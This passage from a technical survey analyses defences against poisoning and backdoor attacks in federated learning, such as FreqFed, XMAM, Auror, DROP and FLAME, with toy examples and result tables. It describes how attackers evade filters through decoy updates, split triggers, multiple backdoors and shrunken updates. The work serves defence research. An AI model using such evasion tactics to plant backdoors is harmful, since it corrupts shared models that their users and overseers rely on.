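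Jeong and colleagues report that FedCC reduced the model's confidence in the attacker's output to nearly zero and improved accuracy under untargeted attacks by about 66%. In their main backdoor test, malicious clients also enlarged their updates, which may have made them easier to find.

*Fedward* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a much worse result for FedCC's clustering against a backdoor whose trigger was split among several clients. About 76% of malicious models escaped detection on non-IID data, although FedCC detected them easily in some settings with IID data. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival defence. The representation also may not be the only cause of the poor result, because FedCC uses k-means, which always divides clients into a preset number of groups.

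Still, the result fits what the layer contains. Jeong and colleagues chose late layers because these are more sensitive to local data, and expected this to make malicious clients easier to detect. Phan and colleagues warn that the same representations can be unstable when the data are non-IID, and compress them with an autoencoder before clustering. Sensitivity to local data helps a filter only if the attacker's data differ from honest clients' data more than honest clients' data differ from one another.

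### Do low frequencies mean anything in a list of weights?

Instead of choosing a layer, FreqFed transforms the weights and keeps part of the result. It uses the discrete cosine transform, familiar from image compression, which rewrites a sequence as a sum of waves. For $N$ numbers $x_0, \ldots, x_{N-1}$, the amount of wave $k$ is

$$X_k = c_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k (2n+1)}{2N}\right)$$

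where $c_k$ is a scaling constant. A small $k$ corresponds to a slow wave, or low frequency. FreqFed applies the transform along the rows and columns of a square matrix of weights and keeps only the entries where both frequencies are low, about an eighth of the total. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients on these entries, clusters the clients with HDBSCAN and averages the models in the largest cluster.

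Fereidooni and colleagues argue that most of the energy in a network's weights is in the low frequencies, and that networks learn low frequencies before high ones. A backdoor adds an artificial pattern, which should shift that energy. They seem to confuse two kinds of frequency in the claim about learning order. Networks first learn slow variations in the function from inputs to outputs, whereas FreqFed measures variations along the order in which the weights are stored.

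In an ordinary layer that order is arbitrary. Suppose an update changes four neighbouring weights by (1, 1, −1, −1). The transform puts 85% of the squared change into the slowest wave after the constant one. If the two middle neurons swap places, the change becomes (1, −1, 1, −1), and 85% of it goes into the fastest wave. Swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections has no effect on the network's outputs. (Within an image filter the order does have a meaning, because neighbouring weights apply to neighbouring pixels.)

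In the toy model, the transform also seems to matter less than FreqFed's design implies. If the transform is scaled to preserve distances, keeping an eighth of the frequencies amounts to selecting coordinates. This makes the smallest detectable shift about 1.7 times smaller in the best case, and about 1.7 times larger if the attack is spread evenly over all frequencies. FreqFed also transforms complete local models rather than updates, so its cosine distance remains sensitive to the length of the update.

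Even so, FreqFed did well in its own tests. The table compares its CIFAR-10 results, in percent, with those of two older defences. Malicious clients made up 25% of the total in the backdoor test and 49% in the other two. The optimised attack tried to damage the model while staying close to honest updates.

| Defence | Backdoor success rate | Accuracy, backdoor | Accuracy, label flipping | Accuracy, optimised attack |
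|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 86.6 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| No defence | 100.0 | 56.0 | 35.8 | 10.0 |
| FLAME | 0.0 | 85.6 | 65.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSight | 0.0 | 83.9 | 63.7 | 54.8 |
| FreqFed | 0.0 | 86.5 | 77.1 | 77.1 |

In Fereidooni and colleagues' comparison, FreqFed, FLAME and DeepSight all held the backdoor success rate to 0% on all three datasets. FreqFed's only advantage against the backdoor was slightly higher accuracy, although the paper calls it the only defence that was effective on all three datasets.

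FreqFed's advantage is much larger against untargeted attacks. This may be partly because DeepSight looks for signs of a backdoor, and FLAME accepts only a group containing more than half of the clients, which leaves almost no margin when 49% are malicious. FreqFed takes the largest group, whatever its size. Since the methods differ in their clustering rules as well as their representations, the comparison doesn't show how much the frequencies contributed.

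The most surprising results come from tests where each client has data from only one class. FreqFed kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 75% under the optimised attack. It also blocked a backdoor when 49% of the clients were malicious and sent almost identical models to form a tight cluster. Fereidooni and colleagues suggest that honest models move in a common direction because they share an objective. That is hard to reconcile with the output layer, where clients with different single classes push different neurons upwards. FreqFed may instead have detected the malicious models by their vector length.

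Fereidooni and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the filter. When the attacker trained a malicious model to keep its low frequencies close to an honest model's, the filter still blocked the backdoor. When the attacker tried to confine the backdoor to high frequencies, the backdoor failed even without a defence, so that experiment shows a limit of the attack rather than the filter's effectiveness.

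### Running the update as a network

DeepSight runs each client's local model on random inputs. *XMAM* (Zhang, Hei and colleagues, 2022) instead loads the update itself into the network, as if it were a complete set of parameters. The server feeds in one fixed matrix, all ones in the paper's experiments, and records the softmax output, so each client is represented by one number per class. The server then clusters these outputs with HDBSCAN and keeps the largest cluster.

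The numbers in an update are small, so a signal probably shrinks at each layer. The final output may reflect little except the changes to the last layer's biases. XMAM would then mostly measure the mix of labels, and would have the same difficulty telling a label flipper from an honest client with unusual data. As an update gets shorter, all the scores also approach zero and the probabilities become nearly equal.

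XMAM's most striking result comes from a test by Zhang, Hei and colleagues in which malicious clients shrank their updates to hide among the honest ones. Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to their neighbours, failed in most cases, while XMAM still separated the two groups. But very short updates are also unusual, and a simple length check, which none of the six methods in the comparison includes, might have caught them.

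The experiments used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Each round had 30 clients, six of them malicious. XMAM blocked three kinds of backdoor while keeping the error rate close to that of plain averaging without an attack. In tests with more malicious clients, it tolerated a share of at least 45% when they sent ordinary poisoned updates, but only about 30% when they shortened the updates.

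In a further test, the attacker knew how XMAM worked and tried to move the global model backwards. XMAM rejected the malicious updates even when the harmful part of each was around $10^{-10}$ in size. Such an update is almost identical to the previous round's global update and does practically no damage, so rejecting it shows only that XMAM can detect something unusual about it, which need not be harmful.

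Zhang, Hei and colleagues warn that XMAM may not work in early rounds, when honest updates differ most. The cats and dogs example is consistent with this, because an honest client's skewed data and a malicious client's flipped labels look most alike before the model has learned the classes.

Comparing ten numbers per client is also fast. Zhang, Hei and colleagues measured 0.0079 seconds for XMAM's screening and 117 seconds for Multi-Krum on the same network.

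### Checking every layer

A server that doesn't know where an attack will appear can examine each layer separately. Zhang, Yang and colleagues write in their review of earlier defences that FLGuardian does this by clustering measurements from each layer, and that it fails if attackers outnumber honest clients.

Suppose a model with a million parameters has 20 equal layers. In the toy model, a shift confined to one layer becomes detectable at about 25$s$ when the server tests that layer alone, compared with 53$s$ when it tests the whole update. If the server tests every layer, it doesn't have to guess which one was attacked, but it makes 20 decisions about every client. If each layer's test wrongly flagged 5% of honest clients, independently of the others, 64% of honest clients would be flagged at least once. Requiring flags in several layers would reduce these false alarms, but it would also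 let through an attack that changes only one layer.

A shift spread evenly over the 20 layers is harder to find by checking each layer separately. It would need a total length of about 112$s$ to show in any single layer, so comparing whole updates as well is still useful.

### How far the results can be compared

The table gives one result for each representation with a measured outcome. FLARE would be the only method on such a list that needs real data at the server.

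| Representation | Tested by | Attack | Client data | Result | Server must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-layer changes and responses | Rieger and colleagues | Backdoor, 10% malicious | Reddit posts | All malicious and no honest clients rejected | Random inputs |
| Penultimate-layer weights | Chen and colleagues | Backdoor with a split trigger | Non-IID images | About 76% of malicious models accepted | Nothing |
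| Low frequencies of the weights | Fereidooni and colleagues | Label flipping, 49% malicious | CIFAR-10, 30% of each client's data from one class | Accuracy 77.1%, against 77.3% with no attack | Nothing |
| Output of the update run as a network | Zhang, Hei and colleagues | Backdoors, 20% malicious | Skewed CIFAR-10 and MNIST | Backdoors blocked, error close to plain averaging | One fixed matrix |

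These results are not enough to rank the methods, because the only poor result comes from a competitor's test and the other three come from the methods' own designers. Each method also uses its own clustering rule, which can matter as much as the representation. A fair test would run the same clustering algorithm on the whole update, the output layer, the low frequencies and the model's responses in turn, with the same attacks and the same skewed data, and count both false rejections and missed attackers.

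### What changes with low-rank adapters

The largest model in FreqFed's experiments, the Reddit word predictor, has about 20 million parameters. Language models can have billions, and developers often fine-tune them by adding a low-rank adapter, the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, to a frozen weight matrix $W$ and training only $B$ and $A$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and an adapter of rank 8, this reduces the number of trained parameters from 16.8 million to about 65,500.

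If clients send only adapters, the server gets some of the benefit of selecting coordinates without the risk of missing part of the malicious shift, because an attacker can change the model only through the adapter. In the toy model, having 256 times fewer coordinates makes the smallest detectable shift four times smaller. But real adapter updates are unlikely to have independent noise, so the actual gain could be quite different.

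Adapters also create a new problem, because different factors can have the same product. With rank 1, $b = (2, 0)$ and $a = (1, 1)$ give exactly the same matrix as $b = (1, 0)$ and $a = (2, 2)$. A server that joined each pair into one vector would find a cosine distance of 0.18 between two clients whose models are identical. It should compare the products instead, and it can do so cheaply, because the inner product of two adapters needs only small matrices:

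$$\langle B_1A_1,\, B_2A_2 \rangle = \mathrm{trace}\big((B_1^{\top}B_2)(A_2A_1^{\top})\big)$$

For rank 8, both matrices inside the trace are 8 by 8. To compare updates instead of complete adapters, the server subtracts the global adapter's product from each client's product and expands the result with the same formula.

Some of the representations would need redesigning. DeepSight cannot count active classes if the output layer is frozen, although it can still compare responses. An adapter cannot run as a network on its own, so the server would have to attach it to the full model before applying XMAM. FreqFed could transform $B$ and $A$, but their rank-8 components are ordered as arbitrarily as the neurons in a hidden layer.

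## What goes wrong when updates are split into a fixed number of groups?

The simplest clustering filters divide clients into two groups based on their update representations and reject the smaller group. But two is only a guess at how many groups the round contains, and the algorithm returns two groups even if the guess is wrong.

### How k-means forms its groups

K-means is a clustering algorithm that divides points into $k$ groups, where the user chooses $k$ in advance. It tries to make the total squared distance from the points to their group's centre as small as possible:

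$$W_k = \sum_{g=1}^{k} \sum_{i \in g} \lVert x_i - \mu_g \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the representation of client $i$ and $\mu_g$ is the average of group $g$. The server starts with $k$ arbitrary centres and assigns each client to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its clients and repeats both steps until no client changes group. The result can depend on the starting centres, so programs usually try several sets and keep the result with the lowest total.

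Suppose a round has ten honest clients and no attacker, and the server describes each client by one number. Six clients have the values 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The other four hold a different kind of data and have the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. If the server sorts the clients into two groups with starting centres at 0.8 and 0.9, the client at 0.8 first joins the four low ones. The centres move to 0.32 and 1.04. That client is now nearer the upper centre, so it switches groups, and the centres settle at 0.2 and 1.0.

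A filter that rejects the smaller group now discards four honest clients, 40% of the round, which raises the average update from 0.68 to 1.0. If the same clients differ in the same way every round, the model never learns from them.

K-means also splits clients that form a single group. If their values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, it cuts the distribution near the middle and places the two centres about 1.6$\sigma$ apart. The filter would then reject almost half the clients for no reason.

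### Auror's two thresholds

*AUROR* (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016) is an early filter based on k-means, with two thresholds to limit such mistakes. For each parameter, the server splits the clients into two groups by the values they sent. If the groups' centres are more than $\alpha$ apart, the parameter counts as an "indicative feature", and the server marks every client in the smaller group as suspicious. It rejects clients marked on more than half of the indicative features, then retrains the model without them.

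Examining one parameter at a time avoids the loss of contrast in whole-update distances. In the earlier example, where an attacker moves 16 coordinates by ten standard deviations each, each of those coordinates would have two clearly separated groups, as long as $\alpha$ is below that separation and well above the 1.6 standard deviations that honest noise alone typically produces.

Shen and colleagues tested Auror on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, dividing the data evenly among 30 clients. Each malicious client filled its whole dataset with copies of one class, labelled as another. With 30% of clients malicious and no defence, the attack on the digits succeeded 96% of the time on average and lowered overall accuracy by 24 percentage points. Auror detected every malicious client when 10% to 30% of clients were malicious. The attack's success rate fell below 5%, and accuracy dropped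 by at most 3 points.

In the test that relabelled 7 as 8, Auror found 64 indicative features, all in the final layer. It marked two honest clients as suspicious on three of them, far below the 50% needed for rejection. The margin was smaller in one traffic-sign test, where Auror found only nine indicative features and marked two honest clients as suspicious on two of them.

These results support using two groups when there is one attack and honest clients have similar data. The method also takes little computation. With 100 clients, each pass of k-means computes 200 distances to the centres, while a method that compares every pair of clients computes 4,950. For a single parameter, the server only has to sort the values and find the best place to split them.

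The threshold $\alpha$ allows the server to conclude that a round has only one group, because the server suspects no clients when there are no indicative features. If $\alpha$ were too low, an honest client would land in the smaller group by chance on a little under half of the features, uncomfortably close to the 50% limit. Shen and colleagues used 0.02 for digits and 0.0045 for traffic signs, and they say the right value depends on the distribution of the training data. A server that cannot see those data has no obvious way to choose it.

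A fixed threshold can also make detection fail abruptly. When 20% of clients were malicious and poisoned 18% of their data, Auror found all of them. It found none when they poisoned 14%, and the attack still succeeded 34% of the time. A model that misreads about a third of the targeted digits is not safe, although Shen and colleagues argue that such a weak attack misses its goal.

The second threshold, the 50% limit, doesn't protect the four clients in the example if their data affect the same output weights in the same way, because they would then be in the smaller group for nearly every indicative feature. Results on less uniform data are also poor. When Nguyen and colleagues reimplemented Auror to compare it with FLAME, backdoors succeeded 100% of the time on all three of their datasets.

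### How an extreme update can hide a backdoor

Squared distance gives extreme points a lot of influence over k-means. Suppose seven honest clients send 1, two clients with a backdoor send 0, and one client sends 10. There are two natural ways to split them:

| Groups | Total squared distance |
|---|---|
| Seven honest clients / two backdoored and one extreme | 66.7 |
| Seven honest and two backdoored clients / one extreme | 1.6 |

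In a round with ten clients, two might send backdoored updates and a third an extreme one. If k-means puts the extreme update in one group and the other nine in another, the server rejects only the extreme update. This slightly increases the influence of the backdoored updates, from two tenths of the average to two ninths. Nguyen and colleagues call an extreme update a honeypot when an attacker sends it as a decoy. An honest client with very unusual data could have the same effect by accident.

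One remedy is to remove extreme updates before clustering. Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022) do this in *RFLBAT* because k-means is sensitive to outliers, which they expect to be more common when client data differ. The server compresses each update to two numbers, adds up each client's distances to all the others, and divides this total by the median total. It drops clients with a ratio above 10, runs k-means, and repeats the outlier check on the group it keeps, with a threshold of 4.

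The threshold has to suit the number of clients. In the example, the extreme client's total is 83 and the median is 11, a ratio of only 7.5. With $n$ clients no ratio can exceed $n-1$, so a threshold of 10 could never remove anyone from a round of ten. Most of Wang and colleagues' tests had 100 clients, where a lone outlier's ratio can easily exceed 10. Several outliers close together are harder to remove, because their closeness lowers their own totals and their presence raises everyone else's.

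### As many backdoors as groups

Nguyen and colleagues object more generally to any fixed number of groups. If an attacker plants at least as many different backdoors as there are groups, at least one backdoor is likely to end up among the honest clients. They base this on the pigeonhole principle. With two groups and two backdoors, for example, there are three kinds of update, counting the honest ones, so some group must hold more than one kind.

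The principle guarantees only that two kinds of update share a group, and those could be the two backdoors. Suppose six honest clients send updates near (0, 0), two clients with one backdoor send (1, 0), and two with another send (0, 1). Grouping the two backdoors together gives a total squared distance of about 2.0, while grouping one backdoor with the honest updates gives about 1.5. K-means minimizes this total, so it chooses the second grouping, and a filter that keeps the larger group accepts that backdoor.

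In this example the two malicious shifts are at right angles. More generally, suppose there are $h$ honest clients and $m$ clients for each of two backdoors, with shifts of equal length. If the spread within each kind is negligible, k-means puts the two backdoors together only if the cosine similarity between their shifts is greater than

$$\frac{m}{h+m}$$

which is 0.25 here. The argument therefore works best for backdoors that have little in common. It also assumes that clients with the same backdoor send similar updates and that honest clients form a single group. If the honest clients already form two groups, a single backdoor is enough to make three kinds of update.

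RFLBAT blocked several backdoors in one of its tests. Wang and colleagues split a trigger into four parts and gave each part to ten of 100 clients. The complete trigger succeeded only 0.8% of the time on MNIST, 4.1% on FEMNIST and 5.1% on Amazon food reviews. This doesn't refute the pigeonhole argument, because all four parts had the same target label, which probably made the malicious updates similar. RFLBAT also keeps the group whose updates are least alike, rather than the largest group.

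With more groups, the clustering can separate more backdoors, but it also splits up the honest clients further. If the server then keeps only the largest group, it rejects more honest clients.

### Letting the data choose the number of groups

The server can instead estimate the number of groups in each round. To be safe when nobody attacks, the method must be able to find just one group.

The silhouette score cannot. For each client, it compares the average distance $a$ to the rest of its own group with the average distance $b$ to the nearest other group:

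$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The server tries several values of $k$ and picks the one with the highest average score. With only one group there is no $b$, so the smallest $k$ it can pick is two. A minimum score helps only if it is high, because a single normally distributed group cut in half along one dimension still scores about 0.55. The honest groups of six and four from the first example score 0.81.

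The gap statistic can return one group. It checks whether splitting the clients reduces $W_k$ by more than it would for points scattered evenly over the same range:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(k) = \mathrm{mean}\big(\log W_k^{\text{even}}\big) - \log W_k$$

The server takes the smallest $k$ whose gap is at least as large as the gap for $k+1$ minus an allowance for chance. Splitting evenly scattered points on a line into two groups reduces $W$ to about 25% of its original value. Splitting a normally distributed group reduces $W$ only to about 36%, so the gap statistic keeps it as one group. For the honest groups of six and four, $W$ falls to 7%, so the gap statistic separates them.

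*FLDetector* (Zaixi Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the gap statistic in a filter that follows clients over several rounds. As *FedSECA* (2024) describes it, the server predicts each client's update from earlier training and scores the client by the average error of those predictions. If the gap statistic indicates only one group of scores, the server rejects nobody. Otherwise it runs k-means with two groups and keeps the clients in the group with the lower scores. This protects honest clients when their scores are alike, but the server makes exactly two groups even if the gap statistic indicates three or four.

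A merge test first makes two groups, then checks whether they are far enough apart to count as different. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) fits two bell curves to one number per client and rejects nobody if the distance between their means is smaller than the standard deviation of either curve. This test can recognise a single group because fitted curves can overlap, but k-means always produces groups that don't overlap. When k-means splits one large, normally distributed group with standard deviation $\sigma$, the centres are 1.6$\sigma$ apart but the standard deviation within each half is only 0.6$\sigma$, so the test would never merge them.

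Spectral clustering starts from a table $S$ of similarities between clients. *FLAegis* (2025) uses it because the server does not have to know the number of malicious groups beforehand. The usual way to find the number of groups is to subtract $S$ from a diagonal matrix of its row sums and look at the eigenvalues of the result. If clients in different groups had zero similarity, there would be one zero eigenvalue per group. Suppose that in the first example the similarity is 1 between clients in the same group and 0.05 between clients in different groups. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0.5, and eight values above 4. The jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups.

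The table shows what each rule would do with no attacker present, if the server then kept only the largest group.

| Rule | One normally distributed honest group | Honest groups of six and four |
|---|---|---|
| Always two groups | Rejects almost half | Rejects four |
| Highest silhouette score | Rejects some clients | Rejects four |
| Gap statistic | Usually keeps everyone | Rejects four |
| Merge test after k-means | Rejects almost half | Rejects four |
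| Merge test after fitting two bell curves | May keep everyone | Rejects four |

The last column is the same throughout because the updates do form two groups. A better estimate of the number of groups cannot show whether either one is malicious.

*FedGrad* (2023) changes how the server chooses between the groups, because the smaller one is not always malicious when client data differ. The server keeps the group containing the client that is closest to its nearest neighbours. This requires an estimate of the number of malicious clients. With an estimate of two, the rule would still keep the group of six in the example and reject the other four clients.

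### DROP adds memory and distillation

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *DROP*, still use two groups but don't rely on them alone. Their server starts with every client in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups. Each time, it picks the pair $A$ and $B$ with the smallest value of

$$\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

Ward clustering repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger would least increase the total squared distance within groups. Syros and colleagues chose it partly because it does not require a preset number of groups, but they give up that advantage by stopping when exactly two remain. In the earlier round with one extreme update, merging the honest and backdoored clients would increase the total by 1.6, while merging the backdoored and extreme clients would increase it by 66.7. Ward clustering would therefore make the same mistake as k-means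 and group the honest and backdoored clients together.

The second stage tracks clients across rounds. The server adds penalty points when a client falls in the suspect group, removes points when it doesn't, and excludes clients with too many points. This helps because random selection sometimes gives malicious clients a majority in a round. If 40% of all clients are malicious and the server draws 20 independently, at least 11 of them will be malicious in about one round in eight. The penalties make occasional mistakes less important, but honest clients whose unusual data put them in the smaller group every round would keep collecting points, and Syros and colleagues allow the server to ban such clients permanently.

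In the last stage, the server uses distillation to try to remove any backdoor that gets through. It trains a copy of the model to match the average output of the accepted clients' models on artificial images produced by a generator. The trigger probably appears in few of these images, so the copy has little chance to learn the backdoor. However, the server needs a small set of clean examples to start the generator.

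Syros and colleagues also tested DROPlet, a version without distillation, which shows the effect of the first two stages alone. The table gives backdoor success rates in percent. Unless otherwise stated, 20% of clients were malicious. CINIC-10 is a larger image set with the same classes as CIFAR-10, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters.

| Dataset and client data | Poisoned data per malicious client | No defence | DROPlet | DROP |
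|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 2.5% | 96.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 1.25% | 85.5 | 91.3 | 1.3 |
| CINIC-10, IID | 2.5% | 98.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| CINIC-10, IID, 40% malicious | 2.5% | 99.6 | 99.7 | 2.4 |
| EMNIST, IID | 1.25% | 94.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| EMNIST, Dirichlet 100 | 1.25% | 93.5 | 86.0 | 1.8 |
| EMNIST, Dirichlet 1 | 1.25% | 93.0 | 93.0 | 16.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 100 | 1.25% | 95.3 | 96.1 | 80.6 |

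Using two groups and a memory of past rounds was enough in several of the IID tests, and it barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack. Without an attack, DROPlet reached 87.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.6% for plain averaging. Even if the server rejects many honest clients, the remaining ones hold similar data, and its mistakes don't necessarily favour the same kind of data every time.

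Distillation stopped the weaker attack on CIFAR-10 that DROPlet missed, but accuracy without an attack fell to 76.1%, and a run took about two hours instead of 30 minutes.

On EMNIST, the grouping failed even under mild skew. With a Dirichlet parameter of 100, a client's share of each class typically varies by only about a tenth, yet the backdoor success rate against DROPlet rose from 1.5% to 86.0%. Variation between runs may explain part of this surprisingly large increase. Distillation made up for the failure on EMNIST, but the same skew defeated the full version of DROP on CIFAR-10.

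## How does FLAME find the honest majority by density, and how much does that contribute?

The filter in FLAME, the defence of Nguyen and colleagues, looks for one dense region that holds more than half of the clients and rejects everyone outside it. It needs no preset number of groups, so the rejected clients can form one group, several or none. The server then clips the remaining updates and adds noise to their average. Most published results test all three steps together, so they don't show how much the filter contributes.

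### One radius or every radius

DBSCAN, the simplest of the density-based algorithms, takes a radius and a minimum number of clients. A client is a core point if at least that many clients, counting itself, lie within the radius. Core points within the radius of each other belong to the same group, and other clients join a group if they are within the radius of one of its core points. DBSCAN labels the remaining, ungrouped clients as noise.

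Suppose a round has five honest clients, A to E, and two malicious ones, X and Y, with these invented cosine distances:

| | B | C | D | E | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| B | | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| C | | | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| D | | | | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| E | | | | | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| X | | | | | | 0.05 |

With a minimum of four neighbours and a radius of 0.25, DBSCAN puts the five honest clients in one group and leaves out X and Y. At a radius of 0.17, it leaves out E as well. At 0.12, no client has enough neighbours and no group forms, while at 0.65 all seven clients are in one group. The server would have to guess a good radius, and the right value changes during training.

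HDBSCAN in effect tries every radius. Nguyen and colleagues follow the version in hdbscan, an open-source Python library whose documentation describes the algorithm in five steps.

The first step replaces the distance between two clients with their mutual reachability distance,

$$\max\{\mathrm{core}_k(a),\ \mathrm{core}_k(b),\ d(a,b)\}$$

where $\mathrm{core}_k(a)$ is the distance from $a$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. This pushes isolated clients away from all others, so that a single stray client is less likely to act as a bridge between two groups. But FLAME sets $k$ to 1. A client's nearest neighbour is never farther away than any other client, so the first two terms can't exceed the third, and the formula just returns the ordinary distance. FLAME therefore gives up HDBSCAN's protection against bridges.

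The second step finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total distance that connects all the clients. In the example, the tree has six links: X–Y (0.05), A–B (0.10), A–C (0.12), B–D (0.15), C–E (0.20) and A–X (0.60).

In the third step, the algorithm goes through these links from shortest to longest and merges the groups at either end:

| Distance | Group formed | Clients |
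|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | X, Y | 2 |
| 0.10 | A, B | 2 |
| 0.12 | A, B, C | 3 |
| 0.15 | A, B, C, D | 4 |
| 0.20 | A, B, C, D, E | 5 |
| 0.60 | everyone | 7 |

The fourth step discards groups below a minimum size. FLAME sets the minimum to $n/2 + 1$ for $n$ clients, which is 4 here after rounding down. X and Y are the closest pair in the round, but a group of two is too small to keep. That leaves the last three groups in the table as candidates.

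The fifth step scores the stability of a group. With $\lambda = 1/\text{distance}$, the score is

$$\sum_{p}\,(\lambda_p - \lambda_{\text{birth}})$$

where $\lambda_{\text{birth}}$ is the value at which the group splits off from a larger one, and $\lambda_p$ is the value at which client $p$ leaves it. A group scores highly if it has many members and they stay together over a wide range of distances.

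Nguyen and colleagues write that HDBSCAN uses the stability values to choose the candidate with the most homogeneous density. A natural reading is that HDBSCAN scores each candidate by the range of distances over which it exists. The group of four would then score 4 × (1/0.15 − 1/0.20) = 6.7, the group of five 5 × (1/0.20 − 1/0.60) = 16.7, and the whole round 7 × 1/0.60 = 11.7. HDBSCAN would select the five honest clients, which is the ideal result.

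### What the library does with a single group

The library gives a different answer because it treats a split as real only if both parts reach the minimum size. Otherwise the larger part continues as the original group, and the clients in the smaller part drop out. FLAME's minimum is more than half of the clients, and two separate groups can't both be that large, so no split counts as real. The only group starts with all the clients, then loses X and Y at 0.60 and E at 0.20. At 0.15 it breaks into two pieces that are both too small, so the last four clients leave together. Its stability score is 2/0.60 + 1/0.20 + 4/0.15 = 35, but the score has no effect because there is no other group to compare it with.

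The library also won't return a single group unless `allow_single_cluster` is on, and hdbscan's *API Reference* lists it as off by default. According to hdbscan's guide to choosing settings, this is because of a possible bias towards the group that contains everything. With the option off, FLAME's minimum size would cause the library to label every client as noise, and the server would have nothing to average. Nguyen and colleagues give the minimum size and the value of $k$ in their appendix on settings but don't mention this option. They presumably switched it on, and anyone who reimplements FLAME with this library has to do the same.

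Even with the option on, McInnes's code for the library lets a client keep the label of a single group only if the client is among the last to leave it. A, B, C and D keep the label, but E becomes noise along with X and Y, although it is three times closer to the honest group than they are. A recent release of scikit-learn has the same rule in *_tree.pyx*.

With these settings, the five steps amount to merging clients in order of distance and keeping the first group that reaches $n/2 + 1$ members. FLAME's algorithm uses cosine distances between whole models, which are tiny. Their small size does no harm because only the order of the merges matters, but their sensitivity to length can change that order.

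The library has a setting that could rescue E. If the server specifies a distance, such as 0.25, every client still in the single group at that distance keeps its label. E would then stay while X and Y would not. But this brings back DBSCAN's problem of choosing a radius. (A version of FLAME for encrypted updates replaces HDBSCAN with DBSCAN and searches for the radius automatically. On CIFAR-10 it caught every malicious client, while the standard version admitted some.)

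### How many honest clients the filter rejects

FLAME's rule handles two cases where k-means fails. In the earlier round with a decoy at 10, it would keep the seven honest clients and reject the decoy and the two backdoored updates. It also works for any number of backdoors, as long as each is far enough from the honest clients. Nguyen and colleagues tested one, two, four and eight backdoors on traffic from household IoT devices, with 40 of 100 clients malicious, and the backdoor success rate was 0% every time.

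The drawback is that the filter rejects many honest clients whether or not there is an attack. Nguyen and colleagues criticise filters with two fixed groups for removing many honest updates when no client is malicious, but their own settings have the same effect. If 100 honest clients send similar updates with random differences, most will join the growing group one at a time or in small clumps. Once the group reaches 51 members, the server rejects nearly all of the rest. In the earlier round with honest groups of six and four, FLAME would keep the six and reject the four, as k-means does.

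The published results for the filter alone fit this explanation. They come from one attack, which trains malicious models to stay close to honest ones.

| Dataset | Malicious share of rejected clients ("TPR") | Honest share of admitted clients ("TNR") |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 22.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 86.2% |
| IoT traffic | 59.5% | 100% |

The Reddit percentages match a round of 100 clients with 10 malicious ones, and the IoT percentages match a round of 100 with 25. If those were the numbers, the filter rejected 45 clients on Reddit, 35 of them honest, and 42 on IoT traffic, 17 of them honest. In the IoT test with several backdoors, 40 of the 100 clients were malicious and the TPR was 95.2%, which is 40 out of 42. So the filter seems to have rejected 42 clients in both IoT tests, although the number of malicious clients rose from 25 to 40. In Rieger and colleagues' Reddit test,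 an earlier version of FLAME likewise kept almost exactly the minimum of 51 clients.

The filter rejects a nearly fixed number of clients, so the TPR depends heavily on how many clients are malicious and is a poor measure of how well the filter distinguishes them from honest ones. The TNR is more useful, and it is perfect on Reddit and IoT traffic.

On CIFAR-10, the filter was not much better than chance. Malicious clients made up 23.8% of the clients it rejected and 13.8% of those it admitted. Random rejection would have made the two shares about equal.

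FoolsGold, an older defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar, separated the clients perfectly on Reddit, with a TPR and TNR of 100%, but caught no malicious clients on CIFAR-10. Adaptive Federated Averaging, also an older defence, was perfect on CIFAR-10 but caught none on Reddit. FLAME's filter was less precise than either at its best, but it was the only one of the five filters compared that caught some malicious clients on all three datasets and never admitted a group that was mostly malicious.

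Nguyen and colleagues designed the filter to remove only the updates with the most impact, which they take to be those with a large difference in angle. They argue that a filter that tried to catch every malicious update would reject too many honest clients. That aim is reasonable, but the minimum group size doesn't really achieve it, because the filter rejects close to half of the clients regardless of how large their angles are.

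These rejections can have little effect on training. Nguyen and colleagues ran FLAME with only honest clients on six types of household device. It needed an average of 1.67 extra rounds of training, and at most 4, to reach 99% of the accuracy achieved without a defence. Each model covered a single type of device, so the clients whose updates the server kept probably had data much like those of the clients it rejected. Rejection would do more harm to clients with rarer data.

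### What clipping and noise contribute

After filtering, the server computes the median length of all the round's updates, including the rejected ones, and shortens any longer admitted update to that length. It then averages the admitted updates and adds random noise to every parameter, with a standard deviation proportional to the same median.

The table gives the results of the whole system, in percent. The first three rows are for the attack in the filter tests.

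| Dataset and attack | Backdoor success, no defence | Backdoor success, FLAME | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 100 | 0 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.9 | 0 | 89.8 | 91.9 |
| IoT traffic | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10, trigger split among clients | 93.8 | 3.2 | 57.4 | 76.2 |
| CIFAR-10, unusual images as triggers | 42.8 | 4.0 | 84.3 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-10, update kept near the global model | 56.1 | 0.5 | 68.8 | 65.1 |

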